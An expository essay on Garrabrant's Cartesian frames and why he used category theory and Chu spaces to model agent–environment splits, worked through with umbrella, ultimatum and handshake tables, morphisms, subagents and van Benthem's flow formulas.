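# Why category theory was chosen as the language for agent–environment splits

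## What is an agent–environment split, and what does a category add to it?

An agent–environment split divides a situation into a part that chooses, the agent, and everything else, the environment. A chess player and their opponent are one example, and a thermostat and its room are another. In October 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a mathematical description of such splits called Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is essentially a table with a row for each option the agent has and a column for each way the environment could be. Each cell contains the world that results from that combination. Mathematicians had long studied the same tables, under the name "Chu spaces", within category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them.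 Garrabrant adopted both the tables and that language, and built much of his theory in it.

A table can be described without category theory. The reasons for using it anyway start with the older model of agents that Garrabrant hoped to replace.

### The cybernetic agent model

Much of AI theory treats an agent as something that exchanges signals with its environment in turns. Hutter (2003) formalised this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as the cybernetic agent model, in which time is divided into cycles. In cycle k, a policy p determines the agent's action yₖ from all previous actions and perceptions. A function q then determines the environment's response, a perception xₖ, from the same history plus the new action. If chance is involved, a probability distribution replaces q. Hutter represents p and q as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The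 machines interact only through two shared tapes, one carrying actions to the environment and the other carrying perceptions back to the agent. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other cannot read.

Each pair (p, q) determines exactly one history y₁x₁y₂x₂… So far the agent and environment play symmetric roles, as Hutter notes. He then breaks the symmetry by splitting each perception into an observation and a numerical reward, and making it the agent's task to collect as much reward as possible. He does this because humans will eventually be on the environment's side, and they want to tell the agent what is good rather than be told by it.

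An agent that knows q can find the best policy by search. AIXI, Hutter's best-known construction, is designed for the case where q is unknown. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and weights each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it, so shorter programs count for more. It drops the hypotheses that its perceptions contradict, and in each cycle it takes the action with the greatest expected reward over the remaining cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to a scientist whose uncertainty about which world it lives in keeps shrinking. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, but it gives theorists a definite picture of ideal behaviour.

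### Agents that live in their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, who stands for AIXI, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts on it only with the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and has no well-defined screen or controller. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her parts can change or work against each other. The paper calls agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and all real agents are embedded.

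Even the notion of choice is hard to define for Emmy. Alexei has a function from button presses to outcomes, so he can look up what each press would give, but Emmy's decision is itself a fact about the world, and only one decision ever occurs. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability of taking the five is 0, and the usual formula for what would follow from taking the five, P(B | A) = P(B & A) / P(A), becomes 0/0.

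Hutter now grants the point about AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe it as a "Cartesian dualist", an agent whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. The problem is worse when the environment contains another AIXI, because the true environment is then not among AIXI's hypotheses. Those hypotheses cover only environments that a program can approximate from below, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI is not one of them.

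Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, having the agent model its own actions by the same rules as its perceptions. They proved that for some sequences of actions the repaired agent never settles on the right prediction, even in a world that only echoes each action back. An adversary has to pick those actions, though, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever pick them itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they sum to one restores learning in deterministic worlds. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts instead with the environment, modeled as a universal computation that also simulates the agent.

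Another complaint about the cybernetic model, and one that matters more for Cartesian frames, is that it comes with one boundary already in place. Anyone who uses it must say at the outset what counts as an action and what counts as an observation, and cannot move the line later. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first of the forum posts in which he set out the theory, Garrabrant asks whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, and he wants a theory that depends less on the answer. A company is a single agent to its rivals but most of the environment to its newest employee. Emmy's case is stranger, because if two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, then whether one of them controls one body or two depends, Demski and Garrabrant note, on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

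Cartesian frames address the complaint about boundaries far more directly than the complaint about embedding. They treat the split as one of many ways to look at the same set of possible worlds. But a frame still separates the agent from the environment, and it still gives the agent a free choice among options. Emmy's 0/0 does not arise because the theory takes her options as given, without determining which one she will take.

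### Cartesian frames, with and without a window

Let W be a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at any chosen level of detail. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that takes an a from A and an e from E and returns a world a · e in W. Hutter's model becomes a Cartesian frame if A is the set of policies, E is the set of environment functions, W is the set of histories, and · sends each pair (p, q) to the one history it yields. This frame omits the model's cycles, tapes and reward. Garrabrant's plan was to recover inputs, outputs and time from the pattern in the table of values a · e.

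In his smaller running example, the weather is rain (r) or sun (s), and the agent either carries an umbrella (u) or doesn't (n), so there are four worlds: ur, us, nr and ns. In the frame C1, the agent decides without knowing the weather.

| C1 | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

In C2 the agent looks out of the window before choosing, so an option is now a policy, a rule for what to do in each kind of weather. With two choices in each of two kinds of weather, there are four policies: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it exactly when it rains (u↔r), and carry it exactly when it is sunny (u↔s).

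| C2 | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

A set S of worlds is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S, because the agent can then guarantee S whatever the environment does. S is controllable if the agent can ensure both S and its complement. In *Cartesian Frames*, a slide talk from the same week as the first post, Garrabrant (2020) lists seven ensurable sets for C1: the two rows, the four sets of three worlds, and W itself. Only the two rows, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, are also controllable. For instance, {ur, us, nr} is not controllable because its complement, {ns}, is a single world and too small to contain a row. The agent of C1 therefore controls only whether it has an umbrella.

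The agent of C2 controls the two sets it shares with C1, plus {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, so it can decide whether its umbrella matches the weather. It has no more power over the weather than before, since every row still contains one rainy world and one sunny one. The table also doesn't mark u and n as the real actions and the other two as rules built from them. We could just as well take "match the rain" and "match the sun" as basic and build u and n from those, and Garrabrant counts this as part of the point.

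Observing something here means being able to make one's behaviour depend on it, and the definition doesn't mention a sensor. A set S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has the option "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". Formally, there must be an option a such that, for every e, the world a · e equals a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and equals a₁ · e if it is not.

Rain, for example, is the set S = {ur, nr}. In C2, the conditional option takes its r cell from the row of a₀ and its s cell from the row of a₁. The table contains all four combinations of a rain cell and a sun cell, so this option always exists, and the agent of C2 observes rain. In C1, the option "carry if it rains, otherwise don't" would be the row ur, ns, which C1 doesn't have. Its agent observes only the empty set and W, which carry no information.

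An agent cannot observe its own umbrella in either frame, because it would need the option "if I have an umbrella, go without, and if I have none, carry one", which no row can satisfy. More generally, suppose S is both controllable and observable, and the environment has at least one option e. Because S is controllable, some row a₁ lies wholly inside S and some row a₀ lies wholly outside it. Because S is observable, some row must implement "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". If that row's cell in column e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is outside S. If the cell is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so nothing can be both controllable and observable when the environment has an option. Garrabrant takes this as a hint of time's direction, with what an agent sees coming before what it does.

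The definitions also have odd consequences. If C2 is given a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, every row ends in the same world m in that column. Since every row then contains m, no set and its complement can both be ensurable, so the agent controls nothing. Yet the meteor counts as observable. All rows agree in that column, so the agent trivially satisfies any condition about the meteor, even though the agent never exists in that world. Garrabrant points this out and keeps the definition. "Observable" here describes the shape of the table and only loosely matches the word's ordinary meaning.

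A table can also have duplicate rows or columns. For example, if the agent of C1 had a third option, to carry the umbrella and hum, and the worlds included umbrellas and weather but not humming, the new row would be ur, us, the same as the row for u. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting the duplicates from both leaves the same table, up to the names of the rows and columns. Garrabrant makes this his main notion of sameness in *Biextensional Equivalence*, the third post of the series, because it classifies frames by the effect that agent and environment have on possible worlds.

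What counts as a duplicate depends on how finely W divides things up. Suppose W has only two worlds, "wet" for nr and "dry" for the other three. The rows of C1 become (dry, dry) and (wet, dry). The four rows of C2 become (dry, dry), (wet, dry), (dry, dry) and (wet, dry), and deleting the repeats gives the table of C1. Looking out of the window adds nothing to the agent's control over whether it gets wet, since carrying the umbrella always keeps it dry.

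### Objects and maps

A category consists of objects and maps between them, also called morphisms. Each map goes from one object to another. A map f from X to Y and a map g from Y to Z compose to give a map g ∘ f from X to Z. Composition must be associative, so in a chain of three maps it doesn't matter which adjacent pair is composed first. Every object must also have an identity map to itself, and composing any map with an identity leaves that map unchanged. The definition doesn't require anything else, including anything about what is inside the objects.

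Ordered sets, for example, form a category whose maps are the functions that preserve order. An ordered set is a set with a relation ≤ that ranks some of its elements, though perhaps not every pair. Numbers can be ordered by size, and the jobs on a building site by which must come first. A function f preserves order if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. These functions can serve as the maps of a category because applying one after another still preserves order, and so does the function that leaves every element where it is.

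Someone who can see which maps exist between ordered sets and how they compose, but cannot look inside the objects, can still recover all of an ordered set P. A map to P from the point, the ordered set with a single element, picks out one element of P, so these maps correspond to the elements. A map to P from the two-element chain 0 ≤ 1 picks out a pair x ≤ y, so these maps correspond to the order. The point can also be identified without looking inside it, because it is the object that receives exactly one map from each ordered set.

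Category theorists define things by their maps to and from other things wherever they can. The usual definition of the product of two ordered sets P and Q is the set of pairs (p, q), with one pair below another when it is below in both places. In the categorical definition, a product is an object with a map to P and a map to Q, such that for any object X that also has a map to each of them, exactly one map from X to the product reproduces both by composition. Any two objects that fit this description are isomorphic, meaning that maps run between them in both directions and undo each other. Since the description mentions only objects and maps, one can try it in any category. A functor is a map from one category to another that takes objects to objects and maps to maps, and respects composition and identities. For example, dropping the order from ordered sets, while keeping the elements and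 the functions, is a functor from ordered sets to sets.

To make Cartesian frames into a category one has to decide what a map between two frames is. Garrabrant uses the standard choice for Chu spaces. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆), both over the same W, is a pair of functions g: A → B and h: F → E such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function on agents goes from the first frame to the second, and the function on environments goes from the second to the first. Garrabrant interprets the pair as an interface between the first frame's agent and the second's environment.

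One morphism from C1 to C2 sends u and n to the rows of the same name and leaves rain and sun unchanged. There is no morphism from C2 to C1. Rainy worlds occur only in the rain columns, so h would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun. Then g would have to send u↔r to a row of C1 with entries ur, ns, and C1 has no such row.

In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post, Garrabrant checks that these morphisms form a category. Only composition takes any work. If (g₀, h₀) goes from the first frame to a second and (g₁, h₁) from the second to a third, with ⋄ for the third frame's function, then for any environment option k of the third frame a · h₀(h₁(k)) = g₀(a) ⋆ h₁(k) = g₁(g₀(a)) ⋄ k, so the composite satisfies the condition too. Replacing the four umbrella worlds with wet and dry is a functor, because an equation between worlds remains true when one describes both sides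 more coarsely. The definition of a product also applies to frames. For example, C2 is the product of the frame in which it is certainly raining and the frame in which it is certainly sunny, where the agent in each chooses whether to carry an umbrella.

The choice of condition on morphisms can change the category even when the objects stay the same, as ordered sets show. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) treats an ordered set P as a Chu space whose rows and columns are both the elements of P, and whose cells record whether the row's element is ≤ the column's. A Chu morphism between two ordered sets is a pair of functions g and h with x ≤ h(y) exactly when g(x) ≤ y. Every such g preserves order, but not every order-preserving function has a partner h. For example, on the chain 0 ≤ 1, let g send both elements to 1. Then g(x) ≤ 0 is false for every x, but 0 ≤ h(0) is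 true whatever h(0) is, so no h satisfies the condition. The category of ordered sets with Chu morphisms therefore has fewer maps than the one with all order-preserving functions.

A category therefore adds to the tables a rule for which comparisons between them count, and a set of definitions that use only those comparisons. The umbrella example needed neither. We found what was ensurable, controllable and observable, and which rows or columns were duplicates, by reading the tables directly. C2 may be a product, but we can write it as a table with four rows and two columns. Garrabrant nonetheless filed *Cartesian Frames* (2021), the paper that followed the posts, under category theory, though its abstract is about an agent's available actions and presents the work as useful for decision theory and formal epistemology. The example doesn't explain why the paper uses a category when the matrix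 can do so much by itself.

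## What reasons did the authors of Cartesian frames give?

Garrabrant explained at length why he wanted Cartesian frames but said far less about why he wanted category theory. The posts that introduce Cartesian frames don't make the case for category theory in one place. The reasons are scattered across remarks that he and his co-authors made in passing between October 2020 and September 2021.

### What the frames were for

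*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, posted on 22 October 2020, ends with a section headed "Why Cartesian Frames?". Garrabrant wanted to replace Hutter's cybernetic agent model with one that would treat the split between agent and environment as an approximation with known limits. He wrote that it would be a good outcome if a fair number of people on the forums where he posted came to use Cartesian frames as naturally as Hutter's model.

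Garrabrant hoped that deriving actions, observations and time, instead of assuming them, would make approximate versions of them easier to find. Time is a particular problem when two agents each try to decide by modelling the other's decision. Each decision seems to have to come after the other, which a model with a single built-in clock can't describe well. Garrabrant thought a notion of time derived from simpler parts might work better.

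He also wanted to compare several ways of dividing up the same world. Most models start from a fixed list of variables, and he doubted that any one list is the true one. For instance, a rough description of a computation might be "earlier", in some logical sense of time, than its exact details, much as you can estimate a long sum before working out the digits. A theory with only one level of description can't express this.

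The remaining problem was how to represent subagents. Game theory handles many players, but it assigns them separate parts of the world, so it has no good way to represent agents that overlap, such as a company and its sales department.

Deriving actions and observations doesn't require a category, as the umbrella tables showed. But comparing carvings and relating a subagent to the larger agent both require some rule for comparing the tables of different frames, and maps are an obvious candidate. This connection is an inference, though. Garrabrant doesn't make it in his case for the framework, where he mentions category theory only in the list of posts to follow.

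### Pearl, game theory and Hutter

He summed up the project as "applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's", and MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the posts with the same line. His slides for the talk that week, also titled *Cartesian Frames*, list Hutter's agent model, Pearl's causality and game theory as the theory's "conceptual parents", but not category theory.

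A Cartesian frame looks like the normal form of a game, a table with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns, but a frame's cells contain worlds instead of payoffs. Garrabrant leaves out payoffs on purpose because he is asking what an agent could do, not what it should or will do.

Games also have an extensive form, a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at the time. Converting a tree to a table is routine, but Garrabrant wanted to recover facts about the tree from the table. His example was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the only possible offers are fair and unfair, the responder has four strategies, because a strategy specifies a reply to each offer.

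| Responder's strategy | Fair offer | Unfair offer |
|---|---|---|
| accept either | fair, accepted | unfair, accepted |
| reject either | fair, rejected | unfair, rejected |
| accept only fair | fair, accepted | unfair, rejected |
| accept only unfair | fair, rejected | unfair, accepted |

This is the table of C2 again, with the offer in place of the weather and accepting in place of carrying the umbrella. If we remove the names of the rows and columns, leaving only the pattern of worlds, the responder can still observe the offer, just as the agent of C2 can observe rain, because the definition of "observable" uses only that pattern.

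The proposer can't observe the reply. Doing so would require an option equivalent to "make the unfair offer if the responder accepts, otherwise the fair one". Neither offer fits that rule against a responder who accepts only fair offers. If the proposer makes the fair offer, the responder accepts, so the rule required the unfair one. If the proposer makes the unfair offer, the responder rejects it, so the rule required the fair one. So the responder can react to the offer but the proposer can't react to the reply, which matches the order of moves in the tree.

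The method recovers who can respond to whom, which is not always the order of events. In C1, where the agent has no window, the weather might be settled before or after the agent packs. Both trees give the same table, so the order cannot be determined from it.

Garrabrant compared his project to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who showed how to infer a diagram of what causes what from a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values of some variables. Garrabrant similarly hoped to infer control, observation, subagents and time from a frame. He considered the game analogy formally closer, but thought the analogy with Pearl better explained why anyone would want the result. Pearl takes the variables as given, whereas Garrabrant wanted to begin with a bare set of worlds.

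This rests on Garrabrant's picture of the world as one enormous static object. Someone who zooms in on part of it sometimes finds that one thing determines another regardless of the rest, so that part behaves like a function. An agent's choice is one example, with several possible inputs and a definite result for each. Lumping or splitting things differently changes which parts look like functions, and Garrabrant wanted a theory in which agency is a special case of such structure.

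In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Garrabrant said that he had finished the work on Cartesian frames unsatisfied, because he had treated the function from A × E to W as basic when it seemed derived. One could see it as a relation between two sets that happens to give exactly one world for each pair. The product A × E needed explaining too, since using it assumes that one can vary the agent and the environment independently. These doubts are about the function at the centre of the theory, and would apply even if he had never used category theory. They led to his next framework, finite factored sets.

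### Maps, symmetry and reuse

Garrabrant comes closest to giving a direct reason for using category theory early in the opening post, where he writes that Chu spaces let one express many relationships between frames. His examples are the sum of two agents, which can take any option that either has, and their tensor, which can do whatever the two could do as a team. Eleven months later, *Cartesian Frames*, the paper he wrote with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, called the ability to define morphisms between frames one of the "novel strengths" of frames. These morphisms are the standard ones for Chu spaces, but they were new for decision matrices, the tables in which decision theorists set an agent's acts against the states of the world.

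In the opening post, Garrabrant also writes that people don't usually think of agent and environment as interchangeable, but that their symmetry "will be a key aspect of Cartesian frames". He says this while comparing frames with normal-form games, where either player can be the one who picks the row, and before he defines any maps. Swapping the players only transposes the table, which takes no category theory. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, posted four days later, proves the categorical version: swapping agent and environment in every frame, and reversing every morphism, gives back the same category. His slides describe that theorem as illustrating the symmetry, which seems right. The symmetry was already in the tables, so it is better evidence for why he liked tables than for why he liked categories.

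In the same post, Garrabrant also reuses existing mathematics. He writes that in this post and the next he will "mostly be discussing standard facts about Chu spaces", adding his own interpretation of them as statements about agency. He borrows much of his notation from linear logic, a field closely tied to Chu spaces, and promises that many of its symbols will turn out to mean something for agents. The definitions already existed, and he then looked for what they could mean for agents. He had warned in the opening post that his interpretation raises different mathematical questions from the ones usually asked about Chu spaces, so he can't have expected the existing literature to answer them all.

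Each of these remarks describes something he found useful or striking once he had the category. He doesn't say they were his reasons for adopting category theory, though that is a reasonable reading.

He came closest to defending a categorical definition for its own sake when he talked about subagents. The definition uses a frame called ⊥, in which the agent picks a world and the environment has only one option. A morphism from a frame C to ⊥ sends ⊥'s one environment option to some option e of C's environment, and it must then send each option a of C's agent to the world a · e. So there is exactly one morphism from C to ⊥ for each e. C's agent is a subagent of D's agent if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning it equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

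The agent of C1, who has no window, is a subagent of the agent of C2 in this sense. C1's morphism for rain is the map from C1 into C2 that matches names, followed by C2's morphism for rain, and the same works for sun. One can think of the agent without a window as the other agent after it has promised to ignore the weather.

Garrabrant admitted to Filan that this definition is opaque, though very short, and that few people would guess it was about subagents. In his other, more recognisable definition, a subagent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options, just as a manager and colleagues together decide what their company does. The two definitions are equivalent, which he said showed that the short one was about something people care about. He also said its simplicity suggested that it was "carving it at the joints". This is a real argument for categorical language, but its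 strength depends on how much brevity matters. A definition can be short because its vocabulary was made for such definitions, and the vocabulary of maps and factoring was made long before anyone applied it to agents.

### The posts of 2020 and the paper of 2021

However, Garrabrant also said that one of his reasons for writing the posts was that he had a new perspective to bring to his colleagues' work. He said that the frames seemed to capture it, but that "the new perspective rather than the mathematical structure per se" seemed important to him. If so, it should be possible to convey the perspective with much less category theory, and the 2021 paper comes close to attempting this.

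The twelve forum posts, which he planned to release between 22 October and 11 November 2020, use category theory almost throughout. The exception is the opening post, which defines ensurable, controllable and observable sets with rows and columns alone. He therefore had working definitions before he introduced the category in the second post, but he went on looking for categorical ones. The fourth post redefines controllable and observable sets in categorical terms, and the eleventh offers eight definitions of observability.

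Herrmann and Lopez-Wild reworked part of this material for philosophers. In *Cartesian Frames*, the three authors say they will concentrate on matrices in the main text and leave categorical details to an appendix. They present a frame as a generalised decision matrix, and their motives change to suit the readers. Deriving time, a prominent motive in 2020, is no longer among them. One motive is now the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. People make decisions using simplified descriptions of their situation, and nothing guarantees that the best act in a simplified description is still best in a more detailed one. The authors hope a precise way of moving between levels of description will help.

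They also wanted to study how individual rationality relates to group rationality. Philosophers have argued that rational people can form irrational groups and that irrational people can form rational ones. In some of that work, a group counts as rational if its members succeed, and the group has no actions of its own. A frame for the whole group gives it actions, which may differ from any member's, so one can judge the group by the same standard as a person, such as maximising expected utility.

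Both motives are about relating one frame to another, so the authors chose the problems for which maps are most useful. Although they moved the categorical details to the back of the paper, this choice kept a good deal of category theory in the main text, including morphisms, the functor that coarsens a description, and the definition of a subagent through ⊥.

The proofs in "Cartesian Frames" give some idea of how useful the categorical language is. With the definition through ⊥, it takes two lines to prove that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. If every morphism from C₀ to ⊥ passes through C₁, and every morphism from C₁ to ⊥ passes through C₂, then every morphism from C₀ to ⊥ passes through C₂. But the paper switches to definitions written with sets and functions to prove its decomposition theorem, which says that one can always reach a subagent in two steps. The larger agent first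 gives up some of its options, and one then takes a single member of the team that remains.

"Cartesian Frames" concludes by proposing future work to develop the categorical framework into an independent foundation for Cartesian frames and to see how far this would streamline proofs and help with problems in formal philosophy. A year after the first post, the authors still regarded the practical benefit of the categorical approach as an open question.

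### How Chu spaces came in

The opening posts, the slides and the 2021 paper don't explain how Garrabrant came to Chu spaces. In the opening post, he says that he renamed them because of his interpretation and that he developed the ideas slowly over the previous year, and he thanks twelve people by name without saying who contributed what. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes the frames without mentioning Chu spaces or category theory. According to Hirsh, in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, MIRI's exchanges with the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, led to a joint summit in May 2021, but the summit took place half a year after the posts.

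Garrabrant more likely started from the table of a game, replaced the payoffs with worlds, and then found that mathematicians already studied the resulting object, called a Chu space. The motives he gave all concern agents, and the three conceptual parents on his slides lead to such a table without category theory. Anyone who then looked up Chu spaces would have quickly found the category, since people mostly study them from a categorical point of view, according to the 2021 paper. This evidence is fairly weak, because authors often explain ideas in a different order from the one in which they had them, and Garrabrant may have known about Chu spaces from the start.

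Even if the category came with the object, he could have kept the tables and ignored the morphisms. He chose to redefine observability in categorical terms and to define subagents through ⊥, and he made different choices in his next framework.

In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Garrabrant why finite factored sets weren't written in category theory. Garrabrant replied that they could be, and that he had already worked out much of the categorical version. He left it out partly because readers could follow the proofs knowing only what a set is, and category theory would add "artificial prerequisites". He also trusted his taste in category theory less than his taste in combinatorics. When he worked categorically, he kept changing things and didn't finish the work.

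The objection about prerequisites also applies to Cartesian frames, since a reader can follow the opening post knowing only what a table is. The worry about taste applies less, because the morphisms, sums and products of Chu spaces were already standard, whereas he would have had to work out the right categorical definitions for factored sets himself. That may be why he was willing to use category theory for Cartesian frames but not for factored sets, although he didn't say so.

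## What do structure-preserving maps say about agents?

Chu spaces came with morphisms, each made of two functions that run in opposite directions. In a morphism from C to D, g maps C's agent options to D's, and h maps D's environment options back to C's. Without h, we could infer little from a morphism about what an agent can do.

Suppose C's agent is to face D's environment. D's environment has an option f that may not appear in C's table, so h translates it into a column h(f) that does. C's agent has an option a that may not appear in D's table, so g translates it into a row g(a) that does. The world a · h(f) in C's table must be the same as the world g(a) ⋆ f in D's table.

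Now suppose that both functions ran forward. Let R be the frame in which it is certainly raining and the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella. Its table is the rain column of C1, the frame without a window. Sending u to u, n to n and rain to rain would then count as a map from R to C1, since every cell of R goes to a cell with the same world and the map doesn't have to cover C1's sun column. But the agent of R can guarantee ur, the world with rain and an umbrella, and the agent of C1 can't, because the sun might shine.

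A backward function must map every column of D, including any that are hard to match. Under the actual definition, there is no morphism from R to C1, but there is one from C1 to R, which keeps the agent's two options and sends R's only column to rain.

### An interface and a comparison of strength

Garrabrant offers two ways to read a morphism in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*. One is the interface already described, which lets C's agent interact with D's environment while each acts as if it were playing its own game. He illustrates this with a table that has C's rows and D's columns, where each cell contains the world that both sides agree on. Every morphism from C to D passes through this intermediate table. The step from C to the table changes only the environment, and the step from the table to D changes only the agent.

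Apart from duplicates, changing the environment can only delete columns, because each column of the intermediate table is a copy of one of C's. Changing the agent can only add rows, because each row of the intermediate table is a copy of one of D's. For example, let D be the frame R with a third option, staying at home. The morphism from C1 to D first deletes the sun column, which gives R, and then adds the row for staying at home.

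Garrabrant's other reading follows from this. If D's agent has all of C's options and perhaps more, and faces fewer environments, then it is at least as strong as C's agent. He cautions that the agent isn't always better off with fewer environments, because a deleted one might have been good for it. In a zero-sum game, where the environment gains whatever the agent loses, the agent can only benefit.

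His example is a student deciding whether to study for a test. If she doesn't study, she gets a C+. If she does, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers for a guaranteed A+, but she decided not to cheat. There is a morphism from her frame today to her frame yesterday, which had one more row, and another to the frame she would have if she knew the teacher was demanding, which has fewer columns. The students in those two frames are both stronger than today's student, but there is no morphism between their frames in either direction. Yesterday's student, for instance, could guarantee an A+, which the student who knows about the teacher can't do.

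The comparison is therefore partial, and Garrabrant notes that two large frames chosen at random will typically have no morphisms between them. In the umbrella example, there is a morphism from C1 to C2, the frame with a window, but none from C2 to C1, so the agent with the window is strictly stronger than the agent without it.

### The handshake

Frames that clearly differ can have morphisms in both directions between them. In Garrabrant's example, the outcome is w₀ by default, but the agent and the environment can produce w₁ by shaking hands. On a literal reading, each of them either offers a hand or doesn't.

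| H | no hand | hand |
|---|---|---|
| no hand | w₀ | w₀ |
| hand | w₀ | w₁ |

The other frame has one option on each side, and its only cell contains w₀. It isn't biextensionally equivalent to H, because H has no duplicates to delete.

One morphism goes from the single cell to H. It sends the agent's only option to the option "no hand", which gives w₀ in both columns. Another goes from H to the single cell. It sends both of the agent's options to the single cell's only option, and sends the single cell's only column back to H's "no hand" column. This works because both options give w₀ in that column.

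The morphism into H gives the agent an extra option. The morphism out of H in effect restricts the environment to keeping its hand down, which makes the agent's two rows identical and the extra option worthless. Garrabrant concludes that "at least as strong" combines two things, having more options and facing an environment that can interfere less. These often go together, but here the agent of H has more options, while the agent of the single cell faces an environment that cannot interfere.

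The agents of both frames can guarantee exactly the sets of worlds that contain w₀. The agent of H can also reach w₁ if the environment allows it, but the morphism to the single cell doesn't preserve that possibility. The maps seem to preserve what an agent can guarantee, but not what it can reach only when the environment allows it.

### What carries over and what doesn't

A morphism from C to D preserves guarantees. If a guarantees S in C, then g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every f, so g(a) guarantees S in D. D's agent can therefore ensure everything C's agent can. It can also control everything C's agent can, since controlling S means being able to ensure both S and its complement. This gives a quicker proof that no morphism goes from C2 to C1, because C2's agent can ensure {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, and C1's agent can't.

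Garrabrant points out that a morphism is a stronger condition than a comparison of ensurable sets, because it gives D's agent a way to copy the strategy of C's agent. We therefore can't replace the maps with lists of ensurable sets. The difference shows up in L, a variant of C1 in which the weather depends on the umbrella. In column x, it rains if the agent carries an umbrella and is sunny otherwise, and column y reverses this.

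| L | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | ns | nr |

The rows of L contain the same worlds as the rows of C1, so the two agents can ensure exactly the same sets. But neither frame has a morphism to the other. A morphism from C1 to L would have to send u to u and n to n, since only those rows contain the right worlds. It would then need a column of C1 that reads ur, ns from top to bottom, like column x, and C1 has none. A morphism from L to C1 is impossible for the same reason. In C1 the weather would have been the same had the agent chosen differently, and in L it would not. This difference affects which morphisms exist but not which sets the agents can ensure.

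Morphisms don't preserve what an agent can observe. Take the agent that always carries an umbrella, whose table is the single row ur, us. It observes every set of worlds, because the only conditional policy it could be asked to follow is "carry if S, otherwise carry", and it already does that. Keeping the option and both kinds of weather gives a morphism from this frame to C1, whose agent can't observe rain. The next morphism goes from C1 to C2, whose agent can observe rain. The agent can therefore observe rain with one option, can't with two, and can again with four. Garrabrant had already noted in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that an agent can lose observables when it gains options, since each new option brings new conditional policies that the agent must also have.

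A theorem about Chu spaces, twenty years older than Cartesian frames, explains why one property carries over and the other doesn't. For tables whose cells contain only "yes" or "no", *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (van Benthem, 2000) determines exactly which statements of first-order logic the morphisms preserve. These statements can use "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is" to describe rows and columns. The paper defines a class of them called flow formulas. In terms of frames, a flow formula is built from claims that a given cell contains "yes" or "no", using "and", "or", "there is an agent option" and "for every environment option". It cannot use "for every agent option" or "there is an environment option".

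van Benthem showed that every flow formula true of C remains true of D whenever there is a morphism from C to D. The proof is an induction, and each step matches the direction of one of the functions. If there is a suitable option a in C, then g(a) is a suitable option in D. If a claim holds for every column of C, it holds for the columns h(f), and therefore for every column f of D. He also proved the harder converse, that any first-order statement with this property is logically equivalent to a flow formula.

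To apply this to frames, we write "yes" in a cell if its world is in S and "no" otherwise. "The agent can ensure S" then becomes "there is an agent option such that, for every environment option, the cell contains 'yes'", which is a flow formula. "The agent can observe S" begins with "for any two agent options", which flow formulas don't allow, and the always-carry example confirms that no rewording can remove it. In the handshake example, "the world w₁ is possible" needs "there is an environment option", which flow formulas don't allow either, so it can be true of H and false of the single cell.

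*Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* proves that, for finite tables, a morphism from C to D exists exactly when every flow formula that makes a complete statement and is true of C is also true of D. The proof finds partners for the rows and columns one at a time. If some row of C had no suitable partner in D, a flow formula could express why each row of D fails. Joining these formulas with "and" would give a statement true of C and false of D, contrary to the assumption. The argument for columns is the same, with "or" in place of "and".

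This gives "at least as strong" a precise meaning. Since there is no morphism from C1 to L, some flow formula must be true of C1 and false of L. One such formula is true exactly when there are two options, one with an umbrella and one without, that lead to the same weather as each other under every environment option. The cells in this example need four possible values instead of just yes and no. Feferman, in *Ah, Chu!*, a letter to van Benthem with a second proof of the main theorem, only asked whether tables with more values were worth pursuing. But the argument for finite tables works for any number of values, because it never assumes that a cell has only two.

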